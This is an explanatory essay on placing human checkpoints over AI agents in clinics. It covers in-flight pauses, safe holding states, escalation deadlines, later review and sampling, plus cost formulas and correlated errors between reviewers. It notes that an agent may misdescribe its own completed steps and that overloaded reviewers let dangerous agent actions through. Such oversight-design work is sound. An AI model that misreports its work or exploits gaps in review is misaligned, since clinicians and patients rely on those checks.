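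The programmers were also at their keyboards. Half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and the programmers had set the task and knew what the result should look like. A nurse responsible for 100 renewals isn't watching any of them. She hears about a case only when a trigger stops it, so she can't interrupt the agent over a problem the triggers miss. An automated check might still outperform tired reviewers in medicine, as it did in programming, but the clinic would have to test that on clinical errors.

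### Why stopping halfway can be dangerous

Suppose a clinic lets its agent switch patients from lisinopril to losartan, another blood pressure drug, if lisinopril gives them a dry cough. The agent cancels a patient's lisinopril, but before prescribing losartan it finds that her kidney test is out of date and stops, as designed. She now has no valid prescription for either drug. If the agent had never started, she would still have her lisinopril and her cough. If it had finished, she would have losartan and need a blood test soon. Either outcome would probably be safer than weeks without treatment.

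Reversing the steps is also risky. If the agent prescribes losartan first and stops before cancelling the lisinopril, the patient may take both, which can damage her kidneys and raise her potassium to a dangerous level. The agent should run every check before the first step and then carry out both steps or neither. The pharmacy connection could still fail between them, so the clinic also has to decide in advance which prescription to restore if that happens. Here it would be the lisinopril, unless the reason for the switch was more serious than a cough.

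Automated insulin delivery has faced this problem for years. People with type 1 diabetes wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and software adjusts the dose every few minutes. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness, and too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, so switching off the pump is unsafe. When the software loses contact with the sensor, it normally returns to a rate that the user has set beforehand. The Austrian Diabetes Association's *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus* explains that this keeps insulin flowing and reduces the risk of ketoacidosis. The software doesn't adjust the dose in this state, so the association advises users to check their glucose closely. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* warns that a badly set rate can keep the user's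 glucose too high or too low.

Thabit, Elleri and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, show how an interruption can go wrong. In their pooled trials, 40 people used automatic insulin control at home overnight, which raised the share of the night with glucose in the target range from 40.7% to 59.2%. But two people had severe low glucose an hour after a lost wireless connection interrupted automatic control. Before the interruption, the software had suspended insulin because it predicted low glucose. If the pumps then returned to their preset rates, as such systems generally do, they resumed giving insulin to people who needed less of it. Thabit and colleagues also identify other likely causes, exercise during the day for one person and an accidental extra dose for the other, so the interruption may not have been decisive.

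A clinic's safe holding state likewise depends on why the agent stopped. If the kidney test is old and the patient has two tablets left, the safest course may be for a clinician to authorise a week's supply while she gets the test. If her lips have swollen, even one more tablet could be dangerous, and she needs a call straight away. The clinic should write a holding state next to each trigger. While the case is on hold, the agent mustn't tell the patient that her prescription is on its way.

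### Deadlines and missing reviewers

A holding state is safe only for a limited time. An older Medtronic insulin system had a deadline built in. According to *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, its software could keep insulin at the maximum rate for up to four hours or at the minimum for up to two and a half. The system then switched to a holding state, a "safe basal" rate, for up to an hour and a half before the user had to take over.

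Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022), in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, tested a newer version in 157 people for about three months. The system was in automatic mode 94.9% of the time and left it 1.2 times per person per week. About 0.5 of those 1.2 weekly exits happened when time at the safe rate ran out because the user hadn't calibrated the sensor or the sensor had expired. Around a quarter of exits happened between midnight and 6 a.m., which is a quarter of the day. Exits were therefore about as likely at night as at other times, and a clinic should expect its triggers to go off at inconvenient times too.

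The deadline for a paused renewal should depend on how much medication the patient has left and how soon going without it could cause harm. Suppose the patient has four days of tablets left when the agent pauses the renewal on Monday morning because the last kidney test is too old. The clinic might give the assigned nurse until Monday evening, then pass the case to the doctor on call. If the doctor hasn't decided by Tuesday evening, the case goes to the medical director, who still has time to arrange a short supply. If nobody responds before time runs out, the agent must not send the original prescription.

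### Taking over a case nobody was following

A reviewer who approves a finished draft sees a complete proposal, but one who takes over a paused case also has to work out what the agent has done, what it has left undone and whether its earlier steps were sound. This uses up some of the time that triggers save. If a complete draft takes two minutes to review and a paused case takes ten, pausing 100 of 1,000 cases instead of reviewing every draft cuts the reviewer's work from 2,000 minutes to 1,000. That is a 50% reduction in time, although the reviewer handles 90% fewer cases.

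The cases an agent hands back to a person are also likely to be the difficult ones. In the crossover study of the older Medtronic system, high glucose was the most common identified reason for leaving automatic mode, accounting for 359 of 1,194 exits. In those cases, users had to take over when their glucose was already hard to control. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* describes a similar drawback of safety caps. When the software reaches its limit, users have to correct high glucose by hand and may give themselves too much insulin.

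Frequent handovers also wear people out. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children and adolescents on an early system had 8.4 exits a week at first and 4.2 by the third month. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* reports that up to a third of users of a first-generation system stopped using the automatic feature within three to six months. Their reasons included frustration with the technology, an unexpectedly high workload, cost and supply problems. Newer systems interrupt much less. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found 0.9 exits a week among 4,120 users, and the users themselves started more than half of these. Clinic staff may not be able to switch an agent off, but if it pauses needlessly too often, they can press for looser triggers or click through the pauses.

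A handover summary can help the reviewer take over faster. Çinpolat's software shows the specialist which rule held a result, and a clinic's summary should also start with the reason for the pause. For the patient who was switching to losartan, it might read: "Stopped at 10:01 because the last kidney test is 14 months old. Lisinopril cancelled at 10:00; pharmacy has confirmed. Losartan not prescribed. Patient has two tablets left and doesn't know about the cancellation. Decision needed by 16:00 today." This shows the reviewer that restoring the lisinopril is more urgent than deciding about the losartan.

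The records system should fill in the summary's list of completed steps from its own log, because an agent that has lost track of its work may describe them wrongly. Like an approval screen, the summary also needs the original test results and the patient's own words, because the agent's account will probably repeat any misunderstanding the agent has. For the same reason, the reviewer needs the ability and enough time to discard the agent's work and restart the case.

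## Correcting an action after it has been carried out

Some wrong actions will get past every trigger because they look normal. Staff can still correct many of them if they find the mistake before it hurts anyone.

### Delay, full review and sampling

Suppose a clinic's agent sends 100 renewals a day without approval. People use "review afterwards" for three quite different ways of checking them.

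With delayed release, the agent sends a prescription, but the clinic's software holds it for, say, 15 minutes before passing it to the pharmacy. Email programs with an "undo send" button work the same way. Anyone who spots a mistake during the hold can delete the prescription. Strictly speaking, the commit point comes when the hold ends. Wang and colleagues describe a research system that gives agents a similar outbox, where software checks outgoing actions before releasing them.

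With full retrospective review, a clinician checks all 100 prescriptions after they have been sent, within a fixed time such as 24 hours. Utah's renewal pilots also include a phase of retrospective review.

With sampling, a clinician checks perhaps five of the 100, picked at random, and nobody checks the other 95. Sampling mainly helps later patients, once the clinic has fixed whatever the reviewer found.

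A hold helps only if someone looks at the prescription or new information arrives before the hold ends. The patient might ring back after ten minutes to say she forgot to mention her swollen lips, or the laboratory might report a high potassium. A hold also delays everyone by 15 minutes, which hardly matters for a blood pressure tablet but could be serious for an emergency scan.

### The timing rule

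A later check protects the patient concerned only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to reverse < time to harm

Correction time is measured from the commit point. Time to detect includes the hours a case waits before the reviewer opens it. Time to decide covers confirming the mistake and choosing a remedy. Time to reverse ends when the correction has taken effect, rather than when it is sent. For example, it ends when the pharmacy has put the tablets back on the shelf.

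Suppose the agent sends a prescription renewal at 9:00 on Monday. The clinic reviews every renewal within 24 hours, but the patient collects her tablets at 13:00, possibly before the review.

Suppose the drug is levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and the agent has renewed an old dose that the patient's doctor lowered last month. The excess builds up slowly, and the clinic puts the time to harm at two weeks, or 336 hours. It would choose a shorter time for a patient with heart disease. The reviewer opens the case after 24 hours, at 9:00 on Tuesday, takes half an hour to decide, and needs another 48 hours to reach the patient by phone, for a total of 72.5 hours. The patient has taken a few tablets that were too strong, but the correction comes well before they could do her much harm.

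Now suppose the drug is lisinopril, the patient has run out, and her lips swelled the last time she took it. She takes a tablet at the pharmacy counter, so the time to harm is four hours and the review could come 20 hours too late.

If deciding takes half an hour and cancelling takes another half hour, the reviewer has to open the lisinopril case within three hours. When reviews are spread evenly over 24 hours, only one in eight starts that early. If reviewers catch 70% of such mistakes, the clinic would correct about nine in every 100 in time, but it could still report that it had reviewed every renewal by the deadline.

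A clinic can also limit how much harm a mistake does before anyone finds it. *GoEX* (2024), a design for software that runs AI agents, combines human review after the action with an undo function, where one is possible, and "damage confinement". For the levothyroxine patient, the clinic could confine the damage by sending two weeks of tablets instead of 90 days' worth until a clinician has reviewed the renewal. If the dose is wrong and nobody can reach her, the tablets will run out after two weeks, though a smaller supply wouldn't protect a patient for whom even the first tablet is dangerous.

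### Cancelling a prescription

For a long time, someone at the clinic had to phone or fax the pharmacy to cancel a prescription. CancelRx is an electronic message that does this through the same network that carried the prescription. When the prescriber stops a drug in the patient's record, the software sends a cancellation with the original prescription's identifying number. If the pharmacy's system finds the matching prescription, it blocks further dispensing and sends back a notification.

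*Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2022) examined about 49,000 cancelled prescriptions for opioids, stimulants and similar drugs from before and after UW Health in Wisconsin introduced CancelRx. The share that the pharmacy had also cancelled within 72 hours rose immediately by 77.7 percentage points and stayed high for the following year. Cancellations had taken about 27 hours on average to take effect at the pharmacy, and after the change they took effect the same day. The pharmacy recorded only dates, so the study can't show whether a cancellation took two minutes or six hours, a difference that is critical for the lisinopril patient.

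Some cancellation messages still need a person to process them. *CancelRx implementation* describes observations of pharmacists three months after the system went live. Of 59 cancellations, 48 arrived through CancelRx, and pharmacists had to match four of those by hand. They said this happened when a prescription had moved to another pharmacy or was more than five years old.

The best figures on whether patients still get a drug after a prescriber stops it come from Johns Hopkins. In *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation* (2023), Pitts, Olson and colleagues measured the share of stopped prescriptions that the health system's own pharmacies still sold to patients. It fell from 8.0% to 1.4% after CancelRx was introduced. Of the 26,127 prescriptions stopped after the change, 85.9% produced a CancelRx message. According to Healio's *CancelRx linked to ‘immediate,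 persistent’ reduction in medication dispensing* (2023), the researchers think most of the remaining sales happened because the records system hadn't sent one.

The 1.4% probably understates the chance that a patient will get a cancelled renewal anyway. Even without electronic messages, patients collected only 8% of the stopped prescriptions, presumably because most of them weren't expecting more of the drug. A patient who has just requested a renewal is expecting it, so she will probably collect it if the cancellation fails. For her, the more useful figure is that about one cancellation in seven produced no message. The study counted only sales made after the prescriber had stopped the drug, so it doesn't cover patients who had already collected theirs.

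Staff should therefore treat a cancellation as unfinished until the pharmacy has acknowledged it. The records company athenahealth explains in *Cancellation message sent to pharmacy when you stop a medication* that its software shows when a cancellation was sent, whether it was delivered and whether the pharmacy acknowledged it. At UW Health, a cancellation that the network can't deliver goes back to clinic staff, who contact the pharmacy themselves, but this works only if someone is watching for returned cancellations. If the first tablet could be dangerous, the reviewer should phone the pharmacy straight away as well as sending the electronic message.

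Cancelling a prescription can also go wrong. *The impact of electronic communication of medication discontinuation (CancelRx) on medication safety* (Pitts, Yang and Woodroof, 2022) describes a pilot in which pharmacies sold no electronic prescriptions after a prescriber had stopped them, but the system also cancelled some prescriptions that nobody meant to cancel. According to the athenahealth page, users can't recall a cancellation and have to phone the pharmacy instead. A correction has its own time to harm, and a patient who loses a prescription she needs may not find out until she is at the pharmacy counter.

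### Records, messages and phone calls

Restoring a deleted allergy entry takes seconds, but the correction also has to reach everyone who relied on the wrong version. The chart's access log lists who opened it between the deletion and the correction. A nurse can use the log to contact those people and check every order they placed in that time. If the record went to another hospital in the meantime, that hospital needs the correction too.

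One action can also leave several changes behind. *Beyond Approved Actions* gives the example of a database update that goes through as approved but also sends a notification nobody approved. Its software checks the lasting changes against what the application approved, and only then lets the work continue. In tests on 206 business tasks, it blocked every incorrect change the researchers tried. A prescription renewal might set off a text saying the tablets are ready, close the patient's request and postpone her kidney test by 90 days. Cancelling the prescription reverses none of these. The clinic needs a list, written in advance, of everything staff must undo along with each action.

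Software can help correct an agent's actions. Wang and colleagues describe a system that records a compensating action for each change the agent makes in other systems, and runs those actions if someone rolls the work back. This works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed. They also warn that returning an agent to an earlier state can make it repeat actions it has already taken, unless the system has recorded them. For example, if a clinic returns its agent to an earlier state to fix a wrong dose, the pharmacy could end up with two prescriptions.

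Messages are harder to take back. If the patient portal lets staff withdraw an unread message, they can do so only until the patient opens it, and an email alert may already have shown her the first line. After that they can only send a correction, and a patient who has read that her scan was normal may not check the portal again for weeks. Someone should phone her, and the correction is complete only when she has understood it. A short hold before sending is therefore more useful for messages than for most other actions, provided that someone uses it to compare the message with the original report.

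Once a patient has the tablets at home, cancelling the prescription achieves little, so the correction depends on a phone call telling her what to stop, what to take instead and which symptoms need urgent help. The levothyroxine patient needs to hear the correct dose, because if she hears only that her tablets are wrong, she may stop taking the hormone altogether. When she requests the renewal, the agent can make any later call easier by asking which number will reach her over the next day.

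### What doctors catch in their own orders

Doctors correct many of their own orders within minutes. The best evidence comes from orders placed for the wrong patient. For example, a doctor who is about to order potassium for one patient may open another patient's chart to answer a nurse's question, forget to switch back, and place the order there. A minute later the doctor notices, cancels the order and enters it again for the right patient.

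When a clinician cancels an order placed for the wrong patient and re-enters it for the right one, the correction leaves a trace in the hospital's records. The retract-and-reorder measure finds orders that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and then places for a different patient within the next ten. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, phoned clinicians soon after 223 such events and confirmed that 170 were wrong-patient orders. They used the measure to estimate that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 in every 100,000 orders, with one inpatient in 37 having an order placed for them that was meant for someone else. Hospitals had barely known about the problem. Adelman (2022), in *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety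 Measures to Capture Violations*, cites an earlier estimate, based on voluntary reports, of nine such errors per hospital per year.

Later work extended the method to orders that clinicians re-enter for the same patient with one detail changed. In Adelman's 2022 report, interviews confirmed an error in 77% of the events that looked like wrong doses and 87% of those that looked like wrong frequencies. The rest were often reasonable changes, for example after a new test result. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians in one large health system placed 21.4 million orders in a year and cancelled 1.8% of them within 30 minutes. More than half of the cancellations in the first 12 hours came within those 30 minutes. For orders that people write, even a short hold would therefore stop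 many mistakes before anyone acts on them.

Adelman and colleagues also ran a randomised trial of two confirmation steps, with 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age and had to click to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before ordering. Compared with no extra step, clicking reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16%, and typing reduced them by 40%. Typing added 6.6 seconds per session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*. Reviewers using approval screens would probably also pay more attention if they had to enter something from the record instead of clicking "confirm".

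*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (2015) describes a confirmation box that doctors in five emergency departments couldn't close for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first and were still 24.8% lower two years later. But the few seconds per session added up to an hour and a half of doctors' time for each event prevented. The measure counts only mistakes that clinicians went on to correct, so the doctors spent that time preventing orders they would have cancelled anyway. The real benefit is preventing similar mistakes that nobody would have noticed, which the measure can't count.

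Hospitals can also use the measure to check whether a sensible precaution works. US guidance once recommended that doctors have only one patient's record open at a time, but Spector and colleagues describe a trial with 12.1 million orders in which this limit didn't reduce wrong-patient orders. The guidance has since dropped the recommendation, and *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* adds that some clinicians had got round the limit by using a colleague's login. Patient photographs look more promising. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a children's hospital system, the odds of a retract-and-reorder event were 40% lower when the record showed the patient's photo, although the study wasn't randomised.

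*Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviewed 15 papers and found very little on how people notice their own mistakes. In one of those papers, doctors said they usually noticed a mistake when they reread an order after signing it. Nurses noticed when an order didn't fit the patient's condition, or when a task they were expecting never appeared on their list.

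All of these people could compare the order with what they had intended. The doctor knew which patient the potassium was for. When an agent writes a renewal, no person has that intention in mind, so no one would have second thoughts during a hold copied from this research. The clinic has to assign someone to review the prescription during the hold, or have separate software check it against the record.

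The measure also stops working when agents place the orders, because Spector and colleagues exclude computer-generated orders. A hospital that moved half its ordering to agents could see its count of events fall by half without being any safer. It could instead count the agent's orders that staff cancel within 30 minutes and ask those staff why. Like the original measure, that count would still leave out mistakes that reach the patient.

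### How long a sample takes to find a mistake

Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of its renewals wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the cases they review. Each review then has a 0.35% chance (0.005 × 0.7) of finding an error, so it takes about 286 reviews on average to find the first one. If the clinic reviews a random 5% of renewals, the agent will have processed about 5,700 by then.

| With 100 renewals a day | Full review | 5% sample |
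|---|---|---|
| Reviews per day | 100 | 5 |
| Average number of renewals before the first detected error | 286 | About 5,700 |
| Average time before the first detected error | 3 days | 57 days |
| Wrong renewals sent by then | 1 or 2 | About 29 |
| Share of wrong renewals the reviewer catches | 70% | 3.5% |

With these figures, more than a third of clinics would still have found nothing after 57 days, and about one in 20 would have found nothing after 170 days. A clinic in that position could easily conclude that its agent makes no mistakes. The 70% catch rate may also be too high. At the one-third catch rate in Biro's simulation, the average wait under a 5% sample would be 120 days.

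If a software update pushed the agent's error rate up to 5%, the reviewer would find the first error in about six days instead of 57. But the agent would make mistakes ten times as fast, so about 29 patients would still have received a wrong prescription by then. That number depends only on the sample size and the catch rate. With five cases a day, a reviewer can spend much longer on each one and will probably miss fewer errors, but even a reviewer who missed nothing would, on average, find the first error only at the twentieth wrong prescription.

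However, at two minutes a case, reviewing the sample takes ten minutes a day, while full review takes more than three hours. A clinic might reasonably accept 29 wrong appointment types before it finds the pattern, but it probably shouldn't accept that many mistakes in renewals that could put someone in hospital.

### Whether later review is only an audit

A doctor might object that reviewing prescriptions after they are issued is just auditing, which improves the clinic's statistics after the patient has already had the wrong tablets. This is nearly true for a 5% sample. Even if every review came in time, it would not help 96 or 97 of every 100 patients with a wrong prescription.

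Full review that meets the timing rule, by contrast, can protect the same person that prior approval would have protected, without making anyone wait. A nurse who finds on Tuesday that the agent has booked the wrong type of appointment for next month can change it before the patient notices. A biller can correct a claim before the bill arrives, and the levothyroxine patient gets her phone call after a few tablets. A later check can't protect the lisinopril patient who takes her tablet at the counter, or someone who has an emergency scan with the wrong dye.

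The reviewer also needs the power to act. If the person who reads Monday's renewals can't cancel a prescription and has to raise the problem at Thursday's meeting, the time to decide is three days, which alone could be longer than the time to harm. The clinic should give reviewers the authority to cancel, a direct number for each pharmacy, and time in the day to make calls.

Reviewing a sample can still help some earlier patients if the clinic follows up on what the reviewer finds. Suppose the reviewer finds the wrong levothyroxine dose on day 57 and traces it to the agent reading an out-of-date field in the record. The clinic can then search all its renewals for the same fault. If that fault caused all 29 wrong prescriptions, about seven were issued in the last two weeks, and the clinic can still call those patients before the dose harms them. It should also call the others, who have been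 on the wrong dose for longer, and arrange blood tests for them.

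## Choosing between the three placements

The law permits more than one placement for many actions, so the clinic has to choose. For each one, it can add up the staff time, the harm from waiting, and the harm from errors that still get through in an average case, then compare the totals.

### What each placement costs

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed this kind of comparison for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. They weighted the cost or benefit of each outcome by its probability. A simple version for checkpoints needs eight quantities:

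| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that the action is wrong |
| L | The harm if it is wrong and nobody corrects it |
| c | The cost of one review |
| w | The harm from making one case wait for a review |
| d | The reviewer's catch rate |
| q | The share of cases that a trigger pauses |
| s | The share of wrong actions that the trigger flags |
| u | The share of the harm that a later correction still prevents |

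L, c and w must be in the same unit, which here is one minute of a clinician's time. A two-minute review therefore has c = 2. If L is 500, the clinic would be willing to spend 500 minutes, a little over eight hours, to prevent one such error.

| Placement | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|
| No checkpoint | pL |
| Approval | c + w + p(1 − d)L |
| In-flight pause | q(c + w) + p(1 − sd)L |
| Full later review | c + p(1 − du)L |

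With approval, every case must be reviewed and has to wait, and the reviewer still misses some errors. With a pause, only some cases do, and sd is the share of errors that the trigger flags and the reviewer then catches. With later review, no case has to wait, but catching an error prevents only a share u of its harm. The clinic can estimate u from the timing rule. It is close to 1 if staff nearly always finish the correction before the patient is harmed, and close to 0 if they rarely do.

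### Three cases with invented inputs

In each example below, the agent is wrong 2% of the time (p = 0.02) and a review takes two minutes (c = 2). The trigger pauses 10% of cases and flags 60% of the errors (q = 0.1, s = 0.6). Reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see under approval and later review, and 80% under the pause. The 80% figure assumes that reviewers stay more alert when more of their cases are wrong, which a clinic would have to test.

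| | Routine renewal | Blood thinner | Urgent treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 500 | 20,000 | 500 |
| w | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| u | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cost with no checkpoint | 10 | 400 | 10 |
| Cost with approval | 6.0 | **123** | 205 |
| Cost with a pause | **5.5** | 208 | 25 |
| Cost with full later review | 5.7 | 318 | **8.5** |

For the routine renewal, the total for approval is 2 + 1 + (0.02 × 0.3 × 500), or 6 minutes. Each placement has the lowest total in one case.

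The renewal result depends heavily on L and on how many errors the pause's trigger flags. If L were 600 instead of 500, later review would be cheapest, and above about 714, approval would be. If the trigger flagged only half of the errors, the pause would cost 6.3 and be the most expensive of the three. But at an L of 600, all three placements cost between 6.4 and 6.6, so a clinic that picks the wrong one loses very little.

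The other two results hold over a much wider range of values. For the blood thinner, approval is the best option at any L above about 614, so the choice is the same whether a serious bleed is counted as 20,000 minutes or 50,000. For the urgent treatment, later review is better than approval unless w falls from 200 to below 3.5.

In most US states, though, an agent can't prescribe an urgent drug and leave the review for later, so the clinic has to reduce w. It usually does this by having a clinician at the bedside make the decision instead of sending a draft to a queue.

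### How good a reviewer has to be

Approval beats no checkpoint if:

c + w + p(1 − d)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides leaves c + w < pdL. The review and the wait must together cost less than the harm the reviewer prevents. Dividing by pL gives the break-even catch rate:

d > (c + w) / (pL)

For the routine renewal, the break-even catch rate is 0.3. The doctors in Biro's simulation caught about a third of the faulty drafts, so approval would barely help, reducing the expected loss from 10 minutes to 9.7. For the blood thinner, the break-even rate is 0.0075, so even a very poor reviewer is worth having. For the urgent treatment, it is 20.2. No catch rate can exceed 1, so even a perfect reviewer would do more harm than good by making patients wait.

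The pause has a lower break-even catch rate because the actions that trigger it are more likely to contain errors. For the renewal, pausing takes 0.3 minutes per action, and the reviewer sees cases whose expected harm is equivalent to 6 minutes per action. The reviewer needs to prevent only 5% of that harm for the pause to break even.

Approval and later review take the same staff time, so the choice between them depends on waiting. If the catch rate is the same for both, approval is cheaper when:

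w < pd(1 − u)L

The right-hand side is the harm from errors that a later reviewer would catch too late. If waiting has no downside, approval is never worse than later review.

A clinic can apply the same reasoning to a single case. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that if an agent's confidence is accurate and the person it asks is always right, the agent does best to act alone only when its chance of being right meets a threshold. The threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error, which is 99.4% for the renewal (1 − 3/500) and about 60% for the urgent treatment.

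They also tested whether eight language models behave this way on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and content moderation. The models' thresholds ranged from about 53% to over 90%, and two models from the same family differed by 38 percentage points. Telling one small model that an error was four times as bad as asking for help raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. The share reached 78.8% when the model also reasoned before deciding. Today's stronger models may do better, but the clinic should still set the threshold itself and measure q and s on its own cases.

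### Inputs that change with the workload

The formulas treat c, w and d as fixed, but all three depend on how many cases the clinic sends for review. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI drafts while other work waits. As the queue grows, each minute spent on one draft delays everyone else, so the team is most efficient when it checks fewer drafts and spends less time on each.

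*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews and then tires. The cases were 125 actions by programming agents, most chosen to be difficult. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent 64% of all actions. The figures mean little for a clinic because Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires and didn't measure it in people, but they show that adding reviews can make a system less safe.

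Suppose a clinic requires approval for every renewal, and the extra work lowers the catch rate from 0.7 to 0.4 and raises the harm from waiting from 1 to 3. The total for approval is then 2 + 3 + 6, or 11 minutes, which is worse than having no checkpoint. A clinic should therefore estimate d and w for the number of reviews it would actually have, not for a quiet week in a pilot.

### What the model leaves out

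A catch rate of 0.7 is an average, and the rate may be close to zero for the kinds of error that both the agent and the reviewer tend to miss. In the spironolactone example, a reviewer who reads the same wrong medication list as the agent will probably approve the renewal, even after a careful review.

Reviewers also block correct actions. Suppose they refuse 2% of sound renewals, and we count each wrong refusal as 100 lost minutes. This raises the average for approval by almost 2 minutes, to 8.0. The average for later review rises to 7.7 if reviewers wrongly cancel sound renewals at the same rate. The average for the pause rises only from 5.5 to 5.7, because few sound renewals reach a reviewer.

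Per 1,000 renewals, this reviewer would approve six wrong ones and refuse about 20 sound ones, while the agent alone would make 20 mistakes. The reviewer makes more mistakes in total, but approval is still worth having because a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong renewal. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, count both kinds of error in a test where software predicts whether a river is too warm for salmon. Review raised accuracy only when the reviewer was right more than about 93% of the time, which was the software's accuracy on the cases reviewed.

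People may be more willing to overrule software than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first reading when it came from an AI system, but they also dismissed a few of its correct findings.

**Unequal harm.** An average L of 500 could mean that the harm from an error is 100 for 95% of patients and 8,100 for the other 5%, perhaps those with failing kidneys. With the other inputs unchanged, the pause has the lowest expected loss for the larger group, and approval has the lowest for the smaller one. Treating the groups separately gives an average expected loss of 3.9 minutes per renewal, compared with 5.5 for pausing under the same rules for everyone. A clinic will often gain more by splitting an action into two rows like this than by estimating the average more precisely.

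**Errors that spread.** The formulas treat each action separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for errors that spread through other unreviewed actions. This term makes it possible for the lowest-cost choice to be reviewing only some actions, rather than everything or nothing. In the paper's example, the expected harm per unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review, and the lowest-cost choice is to review about a fifth of actions. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error. A clinic can make a rougher correction by including in L the harm from every later decision that relies on the action. This correction matters most for changes to shared records.

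In the blood thinner example, the model counts one serious error as equal to 20,000 patients each waiting for an approval. Some people would reject that trade however many patients were waiting, because the patient who bleeds gains nothing from the others' shorter waits. A clinic that agrees can set a limit on how many serious errors may get through, then choose the placement with the lowest total in the model among those that meet the limit. Other duties don't belong in that total at all. If the clinic has promised patients that a doctor reads every cancer result, it has to keep the promise even when later review appears to have a lower total.

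### Why two checks catch less than they should

A clinic can use more than one placement. Suppose approval catches 70% of wrong prescriptions, and a later review catches 70% of the errors that reach it. Out of 100 errors, approval misses 30 and the later review misses nine of those. Multiplying the two miss rates (0.3 × 0.3) is correct only if the checks' errors are independent, meaning that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder for the second reviewer to catch than any other.

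An error that the first reviewer misses is usually harder than average for the second to catch. Suppose 50 of 100 errors are obvious and both reviewers always catch them, while the other 50 are subtle and each reviewer catches 40% of those. Each reviewer catches 70% of all the errors. But the 30 that the first reviewer misses are all subtle, so the second catches only 12 of them. Eighteen get through, twice the nine we would expect from multiplying the two 30% miss rates.

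Figures from a Stockholm hospital show the same effect. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with radiologists on 3,902 head scans, 176 of which showed bleeding. The first radiologist to read each scan caught 86.4% of the bleeds and missed 24. One AI system caught 63.6% of all the bleeds, so if its errors had been independent of the radiologists', it would have found about 15 of those 24, but it found only three. Together they caught 88.1% of the bleeds, compared with the 95% expected from independent errors. The best system found 17 of the 24, for a combined 96.0%, compared with an expected 98.7%. The true figures could be lower, because a scan would have counted as normal if every reader and every system had missed the bleed.

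AI checkers also share blind spots with each other. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information the paper needed. In healthcare, a second AI system might likewise fail to notice that the agent hadn't ordered a needed blood test.

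Using a different model for the second check probably helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared about 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37–46%. The paper also cites an earlier analysis in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), previous research found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A clinic therefore can't assume that more capable models will be better at catching each other's errors.

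A second person's check may not be independent of the first. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) reports on 298 nurses observed in a children's hospital that required a second nurse to check certain doses. Of 3,563 such doses, only 36 had an independent check. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. Compulsory double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, and each took 6.4 minutes on average. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and finish before hearing the first nurse's result. Likewise, a clinic's later reviewer should see the original evidence before learning that somebody has approved the prescription.

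The clinic also has to decide what happens when two checks disagree. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* used past mammograms to simulate breast screening with an AI system as one of the two readers. The AI flagged 111 cancers that were originally found only between screening rounds, but the combined reading caught 27 of them, mostly because the human readers hadn't flagged those patients. Much of the benefit of a second check can be lost if one reviewer can dismiss another's objection. Letting either reviewer stop the action keeps what each one catches but adds false rejections.

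Using the checks on different cases avoids much of the overlap. For the routine renewal, the clinic could pause 10% of cases and review the other 90% afterwards. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors in that 90%, the average time lost falls from 5.5 minutes with the pause alone to 4.8. But errors that set off no trigger tend to look normal. If reviewers catch only 40% of them, the average rises to 5.9 minutes, which is worse than the pause alone. The later review is worth adding only if it catches at least half of these errors.

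### Fifteen safety checks in radiotherapy

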